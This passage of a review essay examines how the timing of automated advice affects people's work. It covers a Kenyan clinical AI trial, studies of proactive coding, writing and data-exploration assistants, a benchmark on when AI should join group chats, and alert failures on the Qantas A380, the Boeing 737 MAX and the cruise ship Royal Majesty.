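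The panel also examined 1,000 model outputs that had produced red alerts. It judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, another 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified.

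Clinicians therefore acted on most red alerts to some extent, but seldom did everything the model recommended. This may be partly because one alert can contain several recommendations, such as reconsidering a diagnosis, ordering more tests and changing the treatment. Unlike the first study, the trial also gave clinicians no special incentives to follow the advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time. In one case, a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Passive alerts like this one and the red highlight in the Boston emergency department can work when they appear where the clinician is already looking.

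The trial may have understated the tool's benefit if clinicians in the control group had learned from it. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so control clinicians who had used AI Consult until April could have kept habits they learned from it. Clinicians in the two groups could also exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

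### Separating timing from the advice

Neither study included a group that received the same advice at a worse time. The control clinicians saw no AI advice, so the fall in errors shows the effect of the whole tool, including its medical knowledge, its pop-ups and, in the first study, the coaching. Comparing versions 1 and 2 also reveals little about the effect of timing, because version 2 changed more than the timing. It also stopped waiting for requests, added alerts that block work, and gave the model more information about local practice.

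The designers saw clinicians struggle with late advice and repeated pop-ups, which is still useful evidence. But they were trying to build a tool that clinicians would use, and did not measure how many diagnoses each trigger improved or made worse. Clinicians might have made almost as few errors with a less convenient trigger, as long as they read the advice before the patient left.

Shadow mode would make a proper test of timing fairly easy. The software could review every visit in the same way and randomly vary when it displays the result. One group of clinicians might see red alerts when they leave a field, and another just before they send the patient to the pharmacy. Physicians could then compare the diagnoses, and the researchers could count how often clinicians changed their plans.

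Penda may already have relevant data. Response times varied during the first weeks, so researchers could check whether clinicians resolved more red alerts when the advice arrived quickly. They would have to control for how busy the clinics were. The software was slowest when many clinicians were using it, and a clinician with a queue of patients may ignore even an alert that arrives quickly.

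## User studies of AI assistants that speak unasked

AI Consult comments on notes that clinicians have to write anyway. Other assistants built on language models track what a person is doing in a code editor, a document or a kitchen, and offer help unasked. Recent studies describe people's reactions to these assistants well, but few measured whether people did better work. Many recorded how often people accepted suggestions, or how they felt about them. None had people keep up a second, dangerous task at the same time. A programmer can safely stop to read a message, but a pilot has to keep the aircraft on course, so bad timing would probably harm a pilot's work more than these studies suggest.

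### Proactive help with programming

Debugging is the part of programming most like diagnosing an engine, because the programmer works back from an error to its cause. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, sampled 100 questions programmers had asked ChatGPT and found that about a fifth concerned bugs. They then built a proactive assistant and tested it with 65 students. The tasks were only partly diagnostic. In one, students added features to an online shop's code, fixed problems in it and wrote tests. In another, they worked with an unfamiliar software package.

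The assistant's timing rules resemble those of the patient engine aid:

- It offered nothing while the student was typing or dealing with an earlier suggestion.
- Once the student had been idle for five seconds, it could show suggestions, but only if 20 seconds had passed since the last ones.
- If the student started coding before the suggestions were ready, it dropped them.
- If the student ran code that produced an error, it offered help immediately.

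Each student spent 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. Students completed 12% to 18% more tasks with the proactive versions. However, the chat assistant could not see the students' code, so part of the gain may have come from students not having to copy and explain their code.

One version was deliberately more persistent. It waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20, showed five at a time instead of three, and worked without the guiding prompts. Students were still more productive with it than with the chat assistant, but only half as many preferred it to the chat assistant as preferred the less persistent version. This result shows that people can dislike an assistant that helps them get more done, but not how much the shorter wait mattered, because three things changed at once.

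Chen and colleagues had their assistant step in right after an error because the programmer is not typing then, but that is also when the programmer starts to think about the cause. Like the veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start, a programmer who sees a proposed fix immediately may follow it too closely. Chen and colleagues could have tested this with a version that waited until the programmer had formed a first idea of the cause.

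In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and Lazaro (2025) had 18 people use three interfaces for similar programming work. The first responded only to prompts. The second added an agent that acted without being prompted, and the third also displayed the agent's presence and the context it was using. People worked more efficiently with the proactive agent than with prompts alone, but it disrupted their workflow. The extra display reduced the disruption, much as pilots found it useful to see what the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had inferred they were doing. The paper also describes trade-offs in how well people understood their code. This matters for debugging because someone who does not understand a fix cannot tell whether it removes the cause or hides the symptom.

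Neither Chen's study nor Pu's gave some people a suggestion during a pause and others the same suggestion in the middle of a line, but *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites both as if they had. It reports that Chen's team found a 17% gain among 24 developers when suggestions came at natural pauses, and it describes Pu's study as interviews with 24 developers. Chen's study tested 65 students and Pu's tested 18 participants, and the gain in Chen's study compares proactive help with ordinary chat, not pauses with other moments. The same passage credits timing with 40% of the variation in whether people accepted help from another assistant, ComPeer. That figure needs to be checked against the ComPeer paper before it is repeated.

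### What people object to

*Oops, Not Now* tested PEARL, the game helper mentioned earlier, with ten people who had studied computer science. The game teaches parallel programming through puzzles. The task is partly diagnostic because players have to work out why a solution failed. PEARL offered advice every time a player added a link to the board, even if it had just sent a message. Players could turn this advice off.

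Four of the ten players objected to the interruptions. One said PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Players seldom objected to the advice itself. Four valued PEARL's explanations as a complement to the game's existing display of other people's solutions, including two who had objected to the interruptions. At least five players minimized PEARL or stopped using it. On average, players rated their frustration at 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the display. One player lost trust after reading advice about a piece that was no longer on the board. Most looked for help only after failing several times, whereas adding a link could trigger PEARL's advice.

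*Oops, Not Now* does not compare how well players solved the puzzles with each tool. The tools also differed in much more than timing, so the frustration ratings cannot be attributed to interruptions alone.

People can also judge the timing of help by how far along they are in their own thinking. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built an assistant called SpotMe and tested it with 16 people who explored a public dashboard of fatal police use of force in the United States. The task was open-ended and did not involve diagnosis. Participants thought aloud, and SpotMe used their speech, screen and mouse activity to decide whether to stay silent, ask if they wanted help, or help directly.

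Thirteen of the 16 participants agreed that SpotMe generally stepped in at appropriate moments. Their comments were more mixed. One felt pressure when SpotMe responded while they were still forming a thought, and another found it "a step ahead of me". A third wanted it to look further ahead. The same suggestion could therefore come too early for one person and too late for another, even if both had the same chart open.

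When participants chose how much initiative to allow SpotMe, seven let it help directly, four made it ask first and two made it stay silent. The other three said it depended on the situation. One wanted direct help with unfamiliar topics but preferred to answer a question first when confident. That preference is reasonable for comfort, but a confident person can be wrong. One of the two who chose silence saw this problem and wanted SpotMe to speak if they were completely misreading the data.

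SpotMe's silence also confused some participants, who took it for a delay until they opened a log that gave the reasons for its decisions not to speak. All 16 participants said that seeing these decisions helped them understand the system. Penda's clinicians likewise took silence for a delay before the green tick was introduced.

SpotMe was also slow. Every 15 seconds, it sent the previous 30 seconds of activity to a language model, which typically took about 13 seconds to reply, so its advice was based on what the person had been doing 13 to 43 seconds earlier. That delay may be acceptable for someone studying a chart, but a pilot could have moved on to another gauge.

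### Choosing the moment from typing and editing

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* points out that a writer who pauses may be stuck, concentrating or rereading, so its software did not rely only on the simplest approach, which is to wait for a pause. After a five-second pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection, a language model checked whether the draft met a condition the writer had set, such as containing a claim without evidence. If it did, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

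Sixteen employees of a software company used this for a week. They often ignored the tags to keep their flow, yet rated their satisfaction at 8.2 out of 10. The tags are passive alerts, so a badly timed one causes little disruption. The study had no group without suggestions and did not measure whether the writing improved.

An assistant can also learn how long to wait. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, describe a program that adjusts the delay between a programmer's last keystroke and the next suggestion:

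1. Once a minute, a language model reads a summary of the programmer's activity and recent code changes, and classifies the programmer as writing new code or debugging.
2. This sets the range of possible delays: 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing new code, and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging.
3. The program calculates the share of suggestions that the programmer accepted in the last minute. If there were no suggestions to judge, it uses zero.
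4. It converts that share into a score *S*, from −1 if the programmer accepted none to +1 if they accepted all. The score changes fastest when the share is around 15%, because the designers judged that people start to find suggestions distracting near that point.
5. It sets a target delay of 1.1 − 0.3*S* seconds for writing new code, or 1.3 − 0.3*S* seconds for debugging.
6. It moves the current delay towards the target by no more than 0.1 seconds.

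For example, if someone writing new code accepts two suggestions out of five, *S* is about 0.81 and the target is 0.86 seconds. A delay of 1.1 seconds then falls to 1.0 for the next minute. If the person then starts debugging and accepts nothing, the target rises to 1.6 seconds.

Nine programmers used the software in their daily work, first with no delay, then with fixed delays of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally with the adaptive delay.

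| Phase | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having any delay. Making the delay adaptive added 3.2 percentage points (p = 0.045), but the evidence for this gain is weak because the test treats 2,257 suggestions from only nine people as independent. The phases also ran in sequence, so the programmers had time to get used to the tool.

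The acceptance rate is a doubtful measure of how much suggestions help. With no delay, a new suggestion can appear after every keystroke, so a programmer may see a dozen for one line and accept at most a few. A delay removes most of these near-duplicates and raises the rate, even if the programmer gets no more useful help. The rate is a better measure of wasted computing, which the designers also wanted to reduce.

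Al Awad and colleagues made the program wait longer during debugging because they believed programmers tolerate interruptions less well then. Chen's assistant instead offered help as soon as an error appeared. Neither team tested its choice of timing. A difference of 0.2 seconds would probably be too small to keep programmers from losing their train of thought.

### A gate that predicts acceptance

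The same team later added a model that estimates how likely the programmer is to accept a suggestion before it is generated. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, trained the model on 2,318 earlier suggestions. It bases its estimate on typing speed, pauses, edits, use of the editor's commands and recent acceptances. If the estimated probability is 10% or less, no suggestion is generated and the editor shows nothing.

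The gate blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Filtering out bad suggestions cannot explain the whole rise, because even a gate that blocked only suggestions the programmers would have rejected would have raised the rate to about 28% (18.4 ÷ 0.65). Perhaps programmers became more receptive once they had fewer interruptions, which would be a benefit of good timing. But the study compared one period with a later one, again with nine regular users, who may have grown more skilled with the tool or moved on to different work.

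Predicting whether programmers will accept a suggestion is also different from predicting whether they need one. Programmers who often used the editor's help functions and automatic fixes were less likely to accept suggestions, and Al Awad and colleagues think this may be a sign of difficulty. A gate that learns this pattern will withhold suggestions when a programmer is struggling, which avoids an interruption but could also hide the hint that would reveal the bug. People do not always want the help they need, so Horvitz's expected-cost rule has the same limitation.

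### Choosing the moment from signs of mental load

Liu and colleagues measured performance and came closer to isolating timing. They gave 32 people multiple-choice general-knowledge questions with five options each, such as how a turbocharger works. The study involved no diagnosis and no concurrent task. Electrodes on two fingers measured changes in skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while software tracked hesitations and changes of direction in mouse movement. When the estimated mental load passed a threshold, a pop-up asked whether the person wanted help. Those who accepted could select any part of the question, and a language model explained it.

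The threshold changed after every question. In the aligned condition, it fell sharply if the person had answered wrongly without an offer of help, so that the next offer would come sooner. It rose sharply if they had declined help and answered correctly. In the misaligned condition, the software made the opposite changes, and in the random condition it changed the threshold arbitrarily. Everyone answered 20 questions to calibrate the sensors, then 20 more in each condition.

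| Condition | Explanations accepted | Correct answers | Extra correct answers per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9.8 | 62% | 0.43 |
| Random | 6.8 | 55% | 0.41 |
| Misaligned | 6.0 | 51% | 0.33 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and uses the 41% score in the calibration block to estimate performance without help. Liu and colleagues use the same block as the baseline for their headline improvement of 21%, which is a gain of 21 percentage points. Aligned timing improved scores by 7 points over random timing, with a 95% interval from 2 to 12.

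People accepted about three more explanations in the aligned condition than in the random one, and each explanation seems to have helped about as much in both. Good timing may therefore have produced even those 7 points mainly by getting people to accept more explanations, rather than by making each one more useful. That helped in this quiz, but it could do harm with an aid that is often wrong.

The method would be hard to transfer to an engine. The software adjusted its threshold according to whether the last answer was right, and it also used the known difficulty of each question. If an aid could already check whether the pilot's diagnosis was correct, it would have a much simpler way to decide when to intervene.

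### Recognizing the current step

*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that is designed to track a person's progress through a physical procedure, using augmented-reality glasses with a camera and motion and sound sensors. Large head movements suggest that the wearer is looking for the next object, and a steady head suggests that they are busy with the current one. The software uses hand movements, the steps already completed and expert knowledge of the procedure to work out which step the wearer is on and whether they have just started it or are about to finish. It checks each conclusion against earlier ones to avoid reacting to a single mistaken reading.

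This order of steps helps distinguish similar actions. Placing a tea bag in a mug and leaving it to steep can look nearly the same on camera, but if the wearer has already put the bag in, steeping is more likely.

The system chose when to speak up to 2.29 times as accurately as competing systems, and 90% of the 20 people in a user study found it useful. Neither figure measures whether people made fewer mistakes, because the first describes the software's performance and the second is a rating. Making tea also follows a known procedure, whereas in a diagnosis the right next step depends on what the last one revealed, so the software has to know the result of a check as well as when it ended.

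Xu and colleagues want the glasses to suggest the next step as the current action nears completion. This avoids a pause when making tea, but the rule also needs care because the interruptive aid in the 2004 simulator prompted people early too.

### Disagreement about the right moment

All of these systems assume that a good moment exists. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested this assumption with a benchmark called PITCH, which keeps each message fixed and varies only where it appears. Groups of two to four people held typed conversations, mostly about research topics or travel and event plans. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus fare. Group members then marked the ideal point for each message and the range of points they would accept, or said it should not appear. The 89 participants made 1,091 judgements.

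Everyone in the group chose the same ideal point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one point that all of them would accept. Where such a window existed, it was typically three turns long. People agreed more when a message answered a direct question and less when it could serve two purposes. For example, a snack suggestion fitted both when the group first raised food and when it returned to the subject much later. A single "correct" moment is therefore a poor target for a group, though a system advising a pilot who works alone has to fit only one person's window.

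Wang and colleagues then tested 15 language models on placing the messages. In the live version, a model received one turn at a time and had to either post the message or wait. People who had not taken part in the conversations did the same task.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal point | Within someone's window | Before every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
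| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | Almost none |

The models could recognize a good moment in hindsight but tended to post before one arrived. They posted too late only 1.0% of the time. Letting them see five turns ahead raised their match with an ideal point to only 22.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to anyone deciding live, because the participants knew how their conversation had gone when they marked their preferences. Nobody received the messages during the conversation, so PITCH measures agreement with preferences, not whether a well-placed message would have improved the discussion.

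The models' written reasoning may explain why they posted early. When they decided to post, 93% of their justifications gave only one reason, that the message fitted the current topic, and about one in 700 addressed whether a later moment would be better.

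## Alerts in cockpits and on ships

Pilots and ships' officers have worked with automated alerts for decades, and accident investigators have described in detail how some of those alerts failed. Their reports show how a failure can unfold but not how often it happens, because investigators rarely study the many trips on which a crew handled the same alerts without trouble. The reports also cannot show how the crew would have done if the alerts had come at other times.

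### Dozens of messages after one explosion

On 4 November 2010, four minutes after Qantas flight 32 took off from Singapore for Sydney, a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's four engines. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how the pilots used the electronic centralised aircraft monitoring (ECAM) system, which detects faults, ranks them and displays a procedure for each. When the pilots finish one procedure, the next appears.

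The first message was about an overheated turbine, and the procedure was to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message returned and the 30 seconds began again. David Evans, a senior captain in one of the rear seats, recalls in Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 Engine Emergency* that the first officer had started a stopwatch. The crew could therefore tell that they had waited long enough, and they shut the engine down.

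Evans remembered 43 messages in the first minute and about ten more after that. In Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012), Captain Richard de Crespigny puts the number of checklists at more than 120. The two men may have counted different things, and some procedures appeared more than once. For example, resetting the fuel computer brought back procedures the pilots had already completed. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the emergency, so the ATSB had to reconstruct the sequence from other data.

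At 43 messages a minute, a new one appears every 1.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read them all. The pilots took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures. If there were 53 messages, that is just under a minute each on average, but some took much longer. At one point the fuel page stayed on the screen for eight minutes while the crew worked out what to do.

The pilots set their own pace. De Crespigny flew the aircraft with the autopilot, which still worked, while the first officer went through the procedures. They asked air traffic control for a holding pattern near the airport. Every ten minutes they checked the fuel and reconsidered whether to continue with the checklists or land. De Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia that the crew discussed everything before carrying out a checklist.

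The pilots also questioned the messages, because ECAM was reporting faults in the yellow hydraulic system too, although all the damage was on the side of the aircraft that housed the green one. They checked the engine and hydraulic pages, decided that ECAM was probably working, and continued. Airbus later confirmed that every message reflected a real condition.

Following a valid message can still be unwise. The crew refused to transfer any more fuel because they did not know whether the damaged fuel system could handle it. Evans recalled a message to move fuel forward from the tail to correct the aircraft's balance, followed by another indicating that this transfer was unavailable.

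Meanwhile, cabin crew who saw the damage and the leaking fuel tried to contact the captain, but the pilots did not respond. The pilots had time to acknowledge a message from the airline but not to answer it.

The aircraft landed an hour and three-quarters after the explosion with no reported injuries, so the flight is poor evidence that a flood of messages ruins diagnosis. The five pilots in the cockpit had a working autopilot, good weather and enough fuel to wait, whereas participants in the 2004 experiment worked alone and steered by hand. The ATSB thought that a normal crew of two would probably have responded similarly but might have taken longer. Evans also hoped that two pilots would have responded similarly, but said nobody would ever know.

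### Many alerts from one faulty sensor

Crews with less time may not be able to slow things down. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. It also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, as well as alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

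One fault therefore looked like several, and the alerts led to different checklists. The most useful checklist was for a runaway stabilizer, the movable tail surface that MCAS was adjusting. It includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety analysis. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the unwanted movement and follow this checklist. It had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement and its direct effects, not the shaking column or the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

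The extra alerts probably made diagnosis harder, but they do not fully explain the crashes. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading, and the column shook throughout. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric motor, and the crew flew on and landed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also discussed the switches and seem to have used them. However, the nose was still heavy, and the flight data suggest that the motor had power again shortly before the crash, so finding the right checklist was only part of the problem. The NTSB also relied on preliminary accident reports, because neither investigation had finished when it wrote.

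It compared the crashes with that of Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after the tubes that measure airspeed became blocked. French investigators found that the series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure.

Patient timing alone would not solve this problem, because even if the alerts appeared one at a time, the pilots would still have to work out that they had a common cause. The NTSB recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) develop standards for diagnostic tools that make the most urgent action clearer, and then require such tools in airliners. Such a tool could replace several alerts with one message about the faulty sensor. It would need to be very reliable, though, because a wrong message could hide the alerts that would reveal the mistake.

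Pilots may also stop responding to alerts that are usually false. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* mentions early versions of an airliner collision-warning system, TCAS, which pilots came to disregard because they thought it raised too many alarms. Parasuraman and Miller compare it to a junior crew member who keeps crying wolf. They give no figures, but an invented example shows how easily false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 encounters between aircraft are dangerous, and that the alarm sounds in all 10 and in 1% of the safe ones. It will sound about 110 times, and only about one alarm in 11 will be real. Because a collision warning cannot be held back for a better moment, the system has to raise fewer false alarms.

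### Silence on the *Royal Majesty*

The opposite failure occurred on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. The ship had at least six ways to alert its officers, and all of them failed.

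| Possible alert | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver | They lasted one second in total. |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver | They stayed on a display about three inches high, but every watch officer testified to not having seen them. |
| An external alarm | The receiver had a switch for one, but nobody had connected an alarm to it. |
| A code marking the position data as invalid | The autopilot's software did not check for it. |
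| The autopilot's position alarm | It was comparing two versions of the same estimate. |
| The depth alarm | Someone had left it on its harbour setting of zero. |

The position alarm was the most misleading. The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. When the GPS receiver also began dead reckoning, it used the same speed and heading data, so the two positions stayed almost identical. The ship drifted more than 30 kilometres without setting off the alarm.

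The officers had learned to rely on this alarm. On earlier voyages, brief losses of the GPS signal had usually set it off, so they had little reason to look for small letters on the receiver. The NTSB thought the alarm's silence had probably reassured them. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used positions from the same GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal the error.

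*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* treats this as a broken expectation. Officers would expect a human navigator who had lost the signal to tell them, and they assumed that all was well when the machine reported no problem. This is a plausible account of the first day and a half, but the officers also missed signs that had nothing to do with the alarms. A second radio navigation system showed the correct position. That evening, lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action and falsely told the captain that he had seen a buoy. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's inaction.

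### What a held message looks like

How much people can learn from an alarm's silence depends on how likely the alarm is to sound when something is wrong. Suppose a ship has a 1 in 100 chance of being off course and its alarm never sounds falsely. If the alarm detects 99% of errors, silence lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If the alarm cannot sound, the chance remains 1 in 100. If a patient system is holding back half of its alarms at any given time, silence lowers the chance only to about 1 in 200.

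A patient design must therefore never let people mistake a held message for a sign that all is well. A blank screen could mean that nothing is wrong, that the person is already doing the right thing, that a message is waiting, or that the system has lost its data. The screen can safely stay blank in the first two cases if people can rule out the other two. A waiting message needs a visible mark. It also needs a time limit, because the soldiers' radio experiment showed that people may never go back to messages a system has set aside.

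When a system loses data, the display people are already watching should change. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers watched a radar map showing the ship's position, and it still looked normal after the GPS signal was lost. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank positions or stop transmitting. Either would have made the autopilot highlight on all its displays that the position was only an estimate. But the receiver's manufacturer had designed it to keep sending positions, with a code marking them as invalid.

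The NTSB concluded in a letter of recommendations that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared positions from independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

### How aircraft rank and hold back alerts

Aircraft designers have built some patience into cockpit alerts by deciding in advance which ones may interrupt. The ATSB describes three levels on the A380:

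| Level | What has happened | Signal | What the pilots should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: warning | A failure affects the aircraft's safety | Red, with a sound | Respond immediately |
| 2: caution | A condition is abnormal | Amber, with a different sound | Take note, then act |
| 1: caution | A system has degraded | Amber, no sound | Take note |

An advisory ranks below these. It opens the relevant system page when a reading starts to drift towards a limit, so pilots can look into a problem before it becomes a failure.

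ECAM also uses the ranking to order the procedures. If a more serious fault appears while the pilots are dealing with a lesser one, its procedure replaces the one on the screen, and procedures for lesser faults are shown later. ECAM is interruptive for urgent faults and patient for the rest, which is broadly consistent with Horvitz's rule about the harm caused by delay. Each step changes colour when the pilots mark it complete, which helps them find their place after an interruption.

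ECAM also divides a flight into 12 phases and suppresses many alerts during the busiest ones, such as take-off and the initial climb. Unlike the 2004 patient aid, it does not detect what the pilot is doing. A fixed rule is predictable, and it avoids the errors in estimating workload that occurred in McFarlane's game and with the soldiers' sensors. However, a pilot may be busy in a phase the designers considered quiet.

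The suppression ends automatically when the phase does. As the Qantas aircraft slowed below 80 knots on the runway, several held messages appeared. This matters because a crew may fail to restore an alarm by hand, as happened on the *Royal Majesty*. The crew normally set the ship's depth alarm to zero in port, to stop it sounding constantly, and to three metres at sea, but on this voyage nobody changed it back. At three metres, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

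Automatic rules can also fail in circumstances their designers did not foresee. ECAM enters its last flight phase only once all the engines have stopped, but the Qantas crew could not shut down the outer left engine, which ran for about three hours after landing. ECAM therefore kept holding back some messages that it would normally have displayed, while the crew decided how to get passengers off an aircraft that was leaking fuel. This probably made little difference, because all but one of the cockpit displays had gone blank.

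An alert that disappears can mislead pilots into thinking the fault is gone. According to the A380 training manual, pilots could treat an alert that vanished as no longer applicable and stop its procedure. On the Qantas flight, nearly all the warnings reset 22 seconds after the first one, then returned 27 seconds later, although the damage had been there throughout.

The A380's status page is a safer way to postpone tasks. Once the pilots have dealt with the alerts, the page lists the systems that no longer work and the procedures to complete before a later phase, such as the descent. The pilots can see which procedures remain, so they do not have to remember them.

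The US certification rule on crew alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, as quoted by the NTSB, requires alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do. Alerts must be easy for pilots to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". A related rule, 25.1309(c), requires designers of warnings to minimize crew errors that could create further hazards.

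Showing that a design meets these requirements is harder. When Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, but it did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and to make those methods part of certification. A suitable test would give pilots every alert that a single failure sets off while they are flying the aircraft, and record how many pilots find the cause. Varying the timing of those alerts would extend the 2004 experiment to the conditions that crews face in an emergency.
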